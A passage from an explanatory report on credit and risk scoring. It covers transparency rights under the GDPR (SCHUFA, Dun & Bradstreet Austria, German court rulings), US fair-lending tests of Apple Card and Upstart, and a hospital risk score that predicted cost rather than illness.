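The federal government has little evidence either. In May 2026 members of parliament asked how many entries in bureaus' files are wrong. The government replied in *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026) that it had no findings and that supervision is a matter for the state authorities. It defended the bureaus by arguing that demand for their services shows that companies consider them suitable. That demand shows that scores are useful to the companies that buy them, but not that they are fair to the people they rate.

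Many companies do not yet use the new score. About a quarter of SCHUFA's business customers were due to start with it, and SCHUFA aimed for half by the end of 2026. Jäger reports that banks will keep using other scores until 2028, and SCHUFA still describes its older scores for individual industries on its website. The woman in the example can calculate her 840 points exactly, but if she applies for a bank loan in 2027, the bank will probably use an older score that she cannot reconstruct. Christine Steffen of the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia criticizes the transition because people cannot tell which score a company is using or how SCHUFA calculated it.

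The government is also funding a study, due to run until the end of 2026, of what a fair and open credit score would require. It includes a comparison with European countries where public bodies run the scoring system.

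## Dun and Bradstreet Austria: trade secrets and the right to an explanation

SCHUFA now publishes the points behind its new score, but many scores remain secret, including the older ones that banks will keep using until 2028. Someone refused because of a secret score still has a right under Article 15 of the GDPR to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in an Austrian phone customer's case, C-203/22, on what this phrase requires and how far a company can rely on trade secrets to avoid giving this information.

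### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A mobile phone company refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman whom the court papers call CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company formerly called Bisnode, had run an automated check and found that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the check. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret protected everything it had not already told her. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the company had broken the GDPR. It had given CK her score and said that certain socio-demographic data counted equally, but this information did not let her understand how it had reached the result.

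That ruling was final, but CK still got no explanation. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had told her nothing new. CK then sued to have the ruling enforced.

The Vienna Administrative Court noticed that the information CK had received showed very good credit standing, although the profile behind the refusal rated her unable to pay €10 a month. Either the company had shown her a different result from the one it gave the phone operator, or it had described its calculation wrongly.

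### What the expert wanted her to see

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the expert listed four items as a minimum:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data get the same value, such as age bands

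The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that its answer could be checked. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Richard de la Tour's (2024) opinion as the CJEU's adviser on the case, adds that the list was to cover at least 25 comparable people, without anonymizing them.

An invented example shows why CK's own data was not enough. A phone company refuses anyone with fewer than 75 points. The bureau that calculates the scores describes its scorecard to a 28-year-old customer, but the description is false:

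| Factor | What the bureau tells her | What it really uses |
|---|---|---|
| Age | under 30: 20; 30 or over: 30 | under 30: 5; 30 or over: 30 |
| Past bills | paid on time: 40; late: 10 | paid on time: 40; late: 10 |
| Default rate in her district | high: 0; medium: 15; low: 30 | high: 15; medium: 20; low: 30 |

She has always paid on time and lives in a district with a high default rate. The bureau's description and the real scorecard both give her 60 points, the first as 20 + 40 + 0 and the second as 5 + 40 + 15. If she believes the description, she will conclude that her district is the problem, because a medium-risk district would have brought her to 75 points and got her the contract. Under the real scorecard, she would have scored 65 there and still been refused. The obstacle is her age, since she would have scored 85 at 30.

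One other customer's record can prove the description wrong. For example, the description gives 70 points to a 45-year-old who pays on time and lives in the same district, but the bureau's files show 85. One matching record would not prove the description right, because a false scorecard might differ from the real one only for people with late bills. The expert therefore wanted a longer list.

But the other customers also have data protection rights, so the Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the company could show their data only to a court or authority. The Vienna court saw a drawback in this, since CK could not then check the explanation herself.

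### The Court of Justice's answer

The CJEU began with the word "meaningful". The Dutch version of the GDPR refers to useful information and the Spanish version to significant information, while the English word can also mean easy to understand. The judges combined these meanings and required the information to be both relevant and intelligible. They concluded that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result.

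The CJEU also relied on the purpose of the rule. People subject to automated decisions can put their case and contest the result, which they cannot do well without knowing the reasons. The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of a decision only in its preamble, which helps courts interpret the articles but creates no rights by itself. The court has now read the right into Article 15.

The CJEU held that a company must describe its process so that the person concerned can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The company cannot avoid this duty by saying that its model is too complicated to explain.

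The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. In the example, the bureau could truthfully tell the customer that she would have got the contract if she had been 30, and that moving to a medium-risk district would not have helped.

The judges also said that if Dun & Bradstreet had not shown CK the profile it made for the phone company, she could demand it under her general right of access to her data. Dun & Bradstreet would also have to explain why that profile differed from the result it had given her.

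The CJEU did not order the company to give CK the formula or other people's scores, which were on the expert's list. For most people, a plain explanation is more useful than a formula. But CK had reason to doubt what the company told her, and a plain-language summary is harder to check than a formula she could apply to her own data.

### Who decides what is a trade secret

Before the ruling, companies could often defeat requests for an explanation by invoking trade secrecy. Austria's data protection act generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a business or trade secret. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2014, under the data protection law of that time, that a credit bureau's formula, weights and comparison groups were trade secrets that took priority over transparency, according to conference slides by Blasek (2025).

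Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. It can limit the explanation, but the person should still receive some information. A member state cannot decide the outcome in advance for every case, so the CJEU held that the GDPR rules out Austria's general exclusion.

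A judge could also use this procedure to check whether an explanation is true, by comparing it with other people's scores without disclosing them. But someone has to request the check, and the judge has to be willing to carry it out, perhaps with another expert. In CK's case, the dispute over a €10 contract had already gone through an authority and three courts.

Weighing trade secrets against the right to an explanation will be difficult for simple scorecards, because a full explanation can reveal the whole secret. In the example, the bureau could tell the customer how her total would change if she were over 30, had paid late, or lived in a medium-risk or low-risk district. Those four numbers, together with her 60 points, are enough to calculate everyone else's score. The bureau could reveal less by mentioning only changes that would have got her the contract. If a model had 250 inputs that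 affected one another, a letter of reasonable length would reveal only a small part of it, but would also explain less.

### The 85.96% score in Wiesbaden

The first major German case to apply the ruling concerned the woman whose complaint had led to the SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, she had applied to TeamBank for a €5,000 loan in July 2018. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%. TeamBank classed this as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan. SCHUFA had no negative entries about her, and she had met her mortgage obligations.

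If 85.96% was her estimated chance of repaying, people with her score would repay about six loans for every one they defaulted on. A lender that needs ten repaid loans to cover one default would lose money on such borrowers, so the classification is less strange than it sounds. But this doesn't explain why someone with her record got that score.

On 19 November 2025 the Wiesbaden Administrative Court held that SCHUFA had violated her right of access by giving her only a general description of its method. SCHUFA must:

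- identify the data it actually used, including whether her neighbourhood played a part
- rank the factors by their influence on her score
- explain why these factors help to predict repayment and how changes in them would alter the score
- explain why 85.96% counted as a high risk

It may keep the formula, the exact coefficients and the make-up of its comparison groups secret.

TeamBank argued that the score was only one of several factors, including income and existing debts. The judges still found that the bank relied on the score enough for Article 22 to apply. SCHUFA had built a special scorecard for this type of loan, which attracts riskier borrowers, and a bank would be unlikely to use a custom model if the results had little effect on its decisions.

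On trade secrets, the judges pointed out that SCHUFA had already announced a score that people could calculate themselves. They saw no plausible reason for it to keep the explanation of its old score secret. That reasoning helps people scored by SCHUFA more than people scored by bureaus that have never promised to publish anything.

The judgment requires Hesse's data protection authority to act against SCHUFA but lets it choose the measures. The court also allowed appeals. By then, more than seven years had passed since the woman applied for the loan, so no explanation could help her get it.

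### What a refused customer has to prove

In the Wiesbaden case the bank had told the authority how it used the score. Most people have no such evidence, and German courts disagreed about how much evidence people needed. The Bayreuth regional court (LG Bayreuth, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, 2025) presumed that a company paying for a bureau's scores relies on them unless proven otherwise. The Nuremberg higher regional court (OLG Nürnberg, *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar*, 2025) required more than a possibility that the score had influenced the decision.

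The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, settled much of this on 21 October 2026, when it set aside four judgments of the Dresden Higher Regional Court against SCHUFA. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a letter that one claimant received from SCHUFA in October 2023. It listed every score of his that SCHUFA had sent to its customers over the previous 12 months, with a rating for each type of data. For inquiries from the same bank, his estimated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter gave no reason for the difference.

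The Dresden judges had ordered SCHUFA to explain more, without asking whether the scores had harmed the man. The Federal Court of Justice held that this matters because the right to an explanation of the logic requires a serious effect on the person, as well as an automated decision. Like the CJEU, it treated the calculation of a score as an automated decision, but the serious effect exists only if another company relies heavily on the score in a decision about a contract. SCHUFA said it had calculated one of the man's scores, the "base score" of 20.22%, only for his own information. If this is true, he has no right to an explanation of that score.

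The claimant has to prove the effect, but the court made this much easier. He needs to show two things:

- The bureau sent a score about him to a company.
- At around the same time, that company or a linked one made an unfavourable decision about a contract with him.

The court then presumes that the score was decisive, and the bureau has to cast doubt on this. For example, if a phone company asks for a score on Monday and refuses the customer on Tuesday, the bureau could try to show that the customer had failed an identity check. Like the customer, the bureau doesn't know the phone company's internal procedures, but it can ask about them more easily because the company is its client.

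The judges based the presumption on the principle that rights under EU law must work in practice. The person, the bureau and the company each hold only part of the information, so a strict burden of proof could make the right worthless. The judges expressly rejected the stricter approach of six higher regional courts, including Nuremberg's. Banks' legal duty to check creditworthiness themselves did not help SCHUFA either, because the duty is not evidence of how much weight a score has in practice.

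### What the bureau has to explain

If the right applies, the 2023 letter was not enough. It gave each type of data a rating from "++" to "–" without stating the criteria. According to Pfitzer, SCHUFA would have to explain these criteria and how it weighted the types of data against each other. It would also have to address obvious puzzles, such as the widely differing figures for the same bank. Like the CJEU, the Federal Court of Justice did not require disclosure of the formula, but it rejected the blanket objection that such explanations would reveal a trade secret.

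The Dresden court must now hear the cases again. Nicolas (2026) reports in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that the court still has to decide how detailed the explanation must be, and that the claimants can improve their requests. The federal judges considered the Dresden order too vague where it referred to the criteria that influence a score "most strongly" and to the "meaningfulness" of the score. They also held that the GDPR gives no right to information about how scientifically sound a scoring model is.

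Section 37a, which took effect a month later, uses similar wording to require bureaus to explain both things. This partly fills the gap, because people no longer have to rely on the GDPR alone for information on how meaningful their score is. But if judges found the phrases too vague to enforce in an order, people and bureaus will probably dispute their meaning in the new law too.

Both sides could claim a victory. SCHUFA celebrated the end of the Dresden judgments, and Nicolas's headline called the outcome a win for the data collectors, while Pfitzer stressed the lower burden of proof. People who have just lost a contract are now better off than under the stricter regional courts, but the Dresden judgments were better for people who simply want to understand their score.

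In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a guest commentary on the news site netzpolitik.org, Hubrig (2026) welcomes the presumption but strongly objects to this second effect, because people get a full explanation only after they have been refused the loan or lost the flat to someone else. She argues that this turns a right that should give people control over their data into a way to limit damage afterwards. She also warns against dismissing the judgments because they concern SCHUFA's old scores, since the same rules will apply to other scoring systems.

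The criticism matters in practice, because under this ruling someone planning to buy a house may have to be refused a mortgage before she can find out what is wrong with her score. US adverse action notices have the same weakness. But the restriction comes partly from the GDPR itself, which ties the duty to explain to automated decisions with serious effects. The text requires the explanation "at least in those cases", which leaves some room for a broader reading, but the German judges did not adopt one. Section 37a probably doesn't solve the problem either, because the authorities regard it as only an exception to Article 22.

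### What a true explanation leaves out

Even a truthful explanation does not show whether a score treats groups unequally. Suppose the bureau in the example really uses the scorecard it described, and 1,000 people under 30 who have all paid their bills on time apply for phone contracts. Of these applicants, 200 belong to an immigrant minority. Applicants from high-default districts get 60 points and are refused, while everyone else gets at least 75 points and a contract.

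| | Minority | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 800 |
| Live in a high-default district | 120 | 120 |
| Refused | 60% | 15% |

The 240 people refused all get the same correct explanation, that they were denied the contract because of their district. None of them can tell from it that the scorecard refuses minority applicants four times as often as others. A list of 25 other people's scores would hardly help. If it had the same mix of people as the applicants, it would include five from the minority, three of them refused, and 20 others, also with three refusals. These numbers are too small to rule out chance, and the list probably wouldn't state anyone's ethnic origin. Finding the gap is usually a job for a regulator or an auditor with access to the model.

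The explanation also does not show whether the district is a good predictor of unpaid phone bills. CK has a right to learn how the company reached its result, which it can explain clearly even if its model predicts poorly.

### An Idaho formula and the US Constitution

In K.W. v. Armstrong, a US case about health benefits, a court examined whether the formula itself was sound. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, pays for support that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home. Idaho used a formula to calculate each person's budget for this support from an assessment of their needs. When the state cut many budgets, people could not find out why, and the state called its formula a trade secret.

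Some of them sued, and the state had to disclose the formula. Experts could then examine how the state built it and what data it used. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula was too unreliable to decide people's budgets and that using it violated their constitutional right to due process. In a later settlement, Idaho agreed to develop a new method. The plaintiffs got more than CK's right to an explanation offers, because they could challenge the quality of the formula as well as learn how it worked.

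They could do so because a state, Idaho, had cut their budgets. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to take away a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Courts treat public benefits that a person qualifies for as property, so Idaho needed fair procedures and a rational basis for reducing them. Private scorers are not states, and a person applying for a loan or a phone contract usually has no legal entitlement to it, so a refusal does not take away anything the Constitution protects.

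Americans facing a private score therefore have only statutory rights, such as the right to be told the main reasons for a credit refusal. If Idaho had bought its formula from a private firm, the state would still have owed people due process, but the firm would normally have had no constitutional duty to them. The GDPR covers both public bodies and private companies, so CK could demand an explanation from a company.

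## Apple Card and Upstart: testing lenders' models for discrimination

Finding out whether a score treats groups unequally requires comparing many applicants, and learning whether the gap is avoidable usually requires access to the model as well. Two US examinations show how much access each step takes. New York's financial regulator investigated the Apple Card after complaints in 2019, and an independent monitor tested the online lender Upstart's model until 2024.

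### The Apple Card complaints

Apple launched a credit card in August 2019, and Goldman Sachs Bank USA made the credit decisions. On 7 November a tech entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses share most property. A co-founder of Apple then reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. A customer service agent could not explain the entrepreneur's case, and the bank made new customers wait six months before they could get a higher limit. Within days, the bank raised both women's limits to match their husbands' and dropped the waiting period.

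The couples could compare only their own offers. The New York State Department of Financial Services could examine much more because it supervises Goldman Sachs Bank USA, which has a New York charter. For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the department reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and obtained the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It analysed the data by regression, which can estimate whether sex still makes a difference among applicants with the same credit characteristics.

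The investigators found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. The bank also had to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the department, and in every case it could identify lawful factors such as credit score, income or missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances often had quite different credit files, for instance because only one of them had signed the mortgage.

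This finding is narrower than it sounds. A lender might approve 80% of applicants with a long credit history and 40% of those with a short one, while treating men and women with the same history identically.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Long credit history | 800 | 500 |
| Short credit history | 200 | 500 |
| Approved | 720 (72%) | 600 (60%) |

A regression that controls for credit history can find no difference between the sexes even if the lender approves far fewer women. The lender could avoid this if another model predicted repayment about as well while relying less on the length of people's credit history. New York's Department of Financial Services, which investigated Apple Card, did not report searching for such a model. It also published none of its estimates, so outsiders cannot tell how large the overall gap between men and women was. It acknowledged that lawful inputs can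 carry past discrimination into credit scores, and called for stronger laws.

The investigation changed customer service more than scoring. Apple's website began to explain which data the bank used, and a new programme gave some refused applicants a list of steps towards approval. More than 70,000 people had enrolled by March 2021, and nearly 5,000 of them had been approved for the card. The department noted that federal law requires lenders to explain refusals but not the size of a credit limit, so the entrepreneur's wife had no right to know the bank's reasons.

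### How Upstart came to have a monitor

Upstart's model scores applicants for loans funded by banks and investors. Since 2014 it has used data that lenders traditionally ignored, including where applicants went to college. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, concluded that otherwise similar applicants paid more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this, but after talks with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organization, it signed an agreement on 1 December 2020 to let an outsider test its model.

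The agreement, which the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020) published, made the law firm Relman Colfax the monitor for two years from its first report. The firm could choose the tests it reasonably considered appropriate under ECOA and the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing and home loans. The companies Sentrana and BLDS worked with it. In a 2020 letter, the CFPB also required Upstart to test for unequal results and research less discriminatory models.

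Upstart changed its use of education data before the monitor ran any tests. It stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and grouped them by graduates' average income instead. It also adjusted the income figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group. If graduates of one of these colleges earn 10% more than the average for this group, the model now treats it like a college outside the group whose graduates earn 10% more than the average for all colleges outside the group.

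### Comparing approval rates

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the third of four public reports, follows the three steps of a disparate impact case. The monitor asked whether the model disproportionately harms a protected group, whether it serves a legitimate business need, and whether there is a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that serves the same need with smaller gaps between groups.

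The main measure for the first step is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's. If a lender approves 350 of 1,000 Black applicants and 1,600 of 4,000 white applicants, the rates are 35% and 40%, and the ratio is 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.875. The monitor investigated further if the ratio was below 0.90 and the gap was unlikely to be due to chance. The 0.90 threshold is stricter than the 0.80 rule of thumb US regulators developed for employment.

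Unlike New York's regulator, the monitor did not first adjust for creditworthiness. It reasoned that even a legitimate criterion may have a less discriminatory alternative, so adjusting for it at the start could hide the problem. In the example above of men and women, this approach gives a ratio of 0.83 and triggers a search for another model.

US lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race, except for mortgages and in a few other cases, so testers have to infer it, typically from surname and address. Suppose that half the Americans with a certain surname are Black and half are white. An applicant with this name lives in a neighbourhood that is home to one in 10,000 Black Americans and one in 40,000 white Americans. The address quadruples the odds that she is Black, which raises the estimate from 50% to 80%. The CFPB has used a method of this kind in its own supervision.

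Some of these guesses will be wrong, and the errors can distort the ratio in either direction. In the loan example, suppose the method classifies 300 of the 1,000 Black applicants as white and 200 of the 4,000 white applicants as Black. If the errors are unrelated to who gets a loan, mixing the groups shrinks the gap. But errors often depend on where people live. The method may mostly misclassify Black applicants in richer, largely white areas, who are more likely to get loans, and white applicants in poorer, largely Black areas. In the last column below, the lender approves 140 of the 300 misclassified Black applicants and 60 of the 200 misclassified white applicants.

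| | True groups | Random errors | Errors linked to neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, "Black" | 35.0% | 36.1% | 30.0% |
| Approval rate, "white" | 40.0% | 39.6% | 41.0% |
| Ratio | 0.875 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

The lender's decisions are identical in all three columns. With random errors, the lender passes the 0.90 test even though its true ratio is too low, and with the other errors it seems to discriminate much more than it does. The Upstart monitor did not test results for Native American or multiracial applicants because it considered the estimates for those groups too unreliable.

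### A gap without a close proxy

The monitor found that Black applicants' approval ratio was below 0.90 in the first quarter of 2021 and again a year later. The gaps for women, and in 2022 for Hispanic applicants, were too small to bring their ratios below 0.90. Upstart called the disparity "an industry-wide challenge" rooted in decades of racial inequity, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. Upstart had changed its use of education data before both measurements, so that change did not close the gap. The change may have narrowed the gap, but the public version of the third report omits many results as commercially sensitive and gives no figure for the ratio.

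The monitor also looked for close proxies, which it defined as variables that help the model solely or largely because they are correlated with a protected characteristic. Several of Upstart's inputs could predict whether someone was 62 or older, much as the account ages in SCHUFA's score can indicate a person's age, but the monitor found too little evidence that this was why they helped to predict repayment. Upstart still agreed to limit their effect. A typical technique is to treat every account older than ten years as exactly ten years old, so that the model cannot distinguish a 45-year-old's long-held credit card from a 70-year-old's.

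The monitor found no close proxies for race, national origin or sex. However, it tested the inputs one at a time, so it could have missed proxies that the model creates by combining them.

### The search for another model

Because Black applicants' ratio was too low, the monitor looked for a less discriminatory alternative. It removed different combinations of inputs, adjusted the settings that control how the model learns, and retrained it many times. For each version, it measured the gaps between groups and the accuracy of the predictions. Upstart predicts both default and early repayment, which costs lenders interest, and combines the errors in both predictions into a single number. A higher number means less accurate predictions.

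Most of the candidates were too inaccurate or did not narrow the gap. Two were worth a closer look:

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Black applicants' approval ratio | higher | at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The monitor thought a court would probably consider Model 2 good enough. Model 2 predicted defaults as well as the existing model did, so most of its extra error seems to have come from predicting early repayment. A model that underestimates default could harm the people it approves, and Model 4 would have approved more people who went on to default.

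The profit figures are rough. They are calculated as if the existing model's predictions were true, although all three models overestimated defaults in a separate check. The data also covers only people who received loans, so if Upstart had been refusing applicants who would have repaid, a more generous model might be more profitable than it appears.

Upstart replaced its model before the analysis ended, so the monitor never recommended Model 2. Instead, it asked Upstart to apply the same search to later versions.

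### How much accuracy a lender must give up

The two sides could not agree on when an alternative is accurate enough. The following invented figures show the error of two models on five batches of loans:

| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 980 | 1,010 | 990 | 1,030 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Alternative | 984 | 1,016 | 995 | 1,035 | 995 | 1,005 |

The monitor looks at how much the existing model's results vary from batch to batch. The standard error of their average is about 9 points, so repeating the exercise with new batches would give an average between roughly 991 and 1,009 about two times in three. The alternative's average of 1,005 falls within that range, so the monitor would accept the alternative. Upstart instead compares the two models on each batch. The alternative is 4 to 6 points worse every time, which is very unlikely to be chance,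 so Upstart would reject it.

Upstart seems to have the better statistical argument. A batch of unusually unpredictable borrowers hurts both models, so uncertainty about future batches is no reason to expect the alternative to catch up. The monitor's range also shrinks as Upstart tests more batches. For the real model, it was 10 points with five batches but would have been about 5 points with 15, barely enough to include Model 2.

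But even a consistent difference can be too small to matter. The monitor argued that Upstart accepts larger swings whenever it launches a model, and that some lenders tolerate a 5% loss of performance before they rebuild one. It also trained two simplified models on loans made before December 2018. The less discriminatory one was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This test is suggestive at best, because the monitor had used data from after 2018 to decide which inputs to remove.

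Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the test was whether the lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less discriminatory means. No court had applied this test to a comparison of two models, and a judge could have sided with either party. Expected profit seems a better measure than statistical uncertainty, and a loss of 3.6% is neither trivial nor obviously prohibitive.

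The monitorship ended in this impasse on 27 March 2024. According to the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart had adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations. It tested for disparities before every update and searched for alternatives when a ratio fell below 0.90. But, citing operating cost, it planned to use its newest search technique only when a ratio fell below 0.80 or the model overestimated a group's default risk. Upstart said its approach could reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

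The monitor's worry about the accuracy standard is convincing. Developers choose the existing model because it scores best on their measure, so almost any alternative will score a little worse. A lender that accepts no loss of accuracy can run an elaborate search for alternatives every year and never change its model.

### Regulation B without the effects test

The monitor did its work while Regulation B still contained the effects test, which the Federal Reserve had added in 1977 based on the statute's legislative history. When the CFPB removed the test in April 2026, it argued that the Federal Reserve should not have relied on that history, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*.

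The consumer coalition NCRC answered the CFPB's argument about wording by comparing ECOA with the Fair Housing Act. The housing act's lending section, which the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling covers, forbids companies to "discriminate" against people "because of" race and other traits. NCRC argued that ECOA's phrase "on the basis of" is at least as broad. This is a good answer to the claim that a statute must mention effects explicitly. However, the Court also relied on 1988 amendments in which Congress seemed to assume that the Fair Housing Act allowed claims based on discriminatory effects, and that argument does not carry over directly to ECOA.

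BLDS, which helped test Upstart's model, and the National Fair Housing Alliance are among the plaintiffs who filed the first of the two suits against the rule, in May 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law blog, reports that they did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and that written arguments are scheduled to run until 12 January 2027. The blog expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, whose majority may well reject disparate impact under ECOA. If the plaintiffs win, that might not help people refused credit before then, because ECOA protects lenders who follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down.

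The change would have made a large difference for Upstart's model. A lender that deliberately uses a proxy for race still breaks the law, as Financial Services Perspectives (2026) notes, but the monitor found no such proxies. It found a gap in approvals and a model that could narrow it, and Regulation B no longer gives lenders a reason to look for either. The same rule restricts another remedy, special purpose credit programmes, which offer loans or better terms to disadvantaged groups. Upstart had proposed one based on where applicants live. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for these programmes.

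The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August 2026, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). An executive order of April 2025 had directed agencies to abandon the doctrine.

The Fair Housing Act still allows such claims, because the CFPB cannot change that statute or the Supreme Court's reading of it. But the Act covers loans for buying, building or improving a home, so it would not cover the Apple Card, and it would cover an Upstart loan only if the borrower wanted the money for something like a new roof.

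State law can cover more. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards decisions based on race, which federal law forbids. The Upstart search shows why it can be hard to tell whether a decision is based on race. Neither Model 2 nor Model 4 used an applicant's race as an input, but the monitor picked them out partly by their results for Black applicants. If courts regard that choice as racial discrimination, a state could hardly require lenders to search for less discriminatory models.

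### Testing a model from outside

If regulators stop looking for unequal results, advocacy groups, journalists and researchers will have to do more of this work. They can test a lender without its cooperation by requesting offers for invented applicants who differ in one respect, as the Student Borrower Protection Center did when it compared colleges. Such a test can show that a particular input affects the offers, but not how the lender's real applicants fare.

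| Question | Outside queries | Data on applicants and decisions | Data plus the ability to retrain the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a different college change the offer? | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Does the lender approve one group less often? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Could another model narrow the gap at little cost? | No | No | Yes |

Outsiders could try to answer the second question by asking real borrowers to share their results, but they would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 36% and 40% (a ratio of 0.90). Volunteers are also unlikely to be typical. Almost everyone who complained to New York's regulator about the Apple Card had expected better terms because of their earlier experience with credit.

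Outside testers also run legal risks. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to enter a computer system without authorization. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., held that researchers who planned to test job websites for discrimination with fictitious profiles would not commit this crime just by breaking the sites' terms of service. In a different case in 2021, the Supreme Court held that the act does not cover people who misuse information they are allowed to obtain. But it did not decide whether a written ban can make part of a system off limits without a technical barrier.

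A lender could still sue testers for breach of contract if its terms prohibit automated queries or false information. Testers who submit false loan applications also risk prosecution, because knowingly making a false statement to influence a federally insured bank's decision on a loan is a separate crime. Testers who only request quotes face less legal risk but learn less.

The monitor's inside access required cumbersome safeguards for confidential information, which made its tests much slower than tests by a regulator or Upstart itself would have been. The monitor suspects that many other companies would have refused to share as much. It recommends that governments set up secure facilities where approved researchers can work with confidential lending data, which the CFPB has considered for mortgages but not adopted. It also wants lenders to report data on personal loans, car loans and credit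 cards as they already do for mortgages, including applicants' self-reported race and sex, so that testers no longer have to guess race from surnames and addresses.

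## A hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

The Upstart monitor tried many inputs and settings, but every version of the model still predicted default and early repayment. The monitor had no reason to question those targets, because lenders want to know whether people will repay. In health care, a widely used score predicted patients' costs when its users wanted to know how sick patients were, which produced a large racial gap.

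### Sicker at the same score

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex health needs. Places are limited, so they buy risk scores to help choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one such score, which was typical of the industry and affected millions of patients.

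The researchers grouped patients at an academic medical center by score and compared the health of Black and white patients within each group. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score and showed more signs of uncontrolled illness. If the score measured need, the two groups should have been about equally ill.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. If the number of places stayed the same, the score excluded about 62% of the Black patients who should have been given a place.

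The researchers took their results to the company that made the score, which confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to a summary by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. The problem was therefore not limited to one hospital. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a later article, stresses that the findings concern a single algorithm at one medical center and may not apply elsewhere. This is a fair caution about the exact percentages, and other companies' scores might be better or worse.

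### How equal illness led to unequal scores

The score, which didn't use race, predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and hospitals treated the result as a measure of how ill the patient was. Cost and illness are related because sick people generally need more care. But Black patients face more barriers to getting care, so less money is spent on them than on white patients with the same needs.

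Suppose two patients, one white and one Black, each have five chronic conditions. The white patient sees her doctors regularly, and her care costs $10,000 a year. The Black patient lives far from a clinic and can't easily take time off work, so she misses appointments and her care costs $7,500. A model that correctly predicts next year's spending will rank the white patient higher. If the programme admits only patients with predicted costs of at least $8,000, it will turn down the Black patient even though she is just as ill.

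This 25% gap can have a disproportionately large effect on a whole programme. The invented figures below describe a hospital's sickest patients. The hospital has 110 places in the programme, and care for a Black patient always costs 25% less than care for a white patient with the same number of conditions.

| Chronic conditions | White patients | Cost of each | Black patients | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
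| 6 | 20 | $12,000 | 20 | $9,000 |
| 5 | 40 | $10,000 | 30 | $7,500 |
| 4 | 30 | $8,000 | 30 | $6,000 |

If the hospital ranks patients by cost, the 110 places go to all 90 white patients, who have an average of 4.9 conditions, and the 20 Black patients with six conditions. Black patients get 18% of the places. If the hospital ranks patients by the number of conditions instead, the places go to everyone with five or six. Thirty Black patients with five conditions replace 30 white patients with four, and Black patients get 50 of the 110 places, or 45%.

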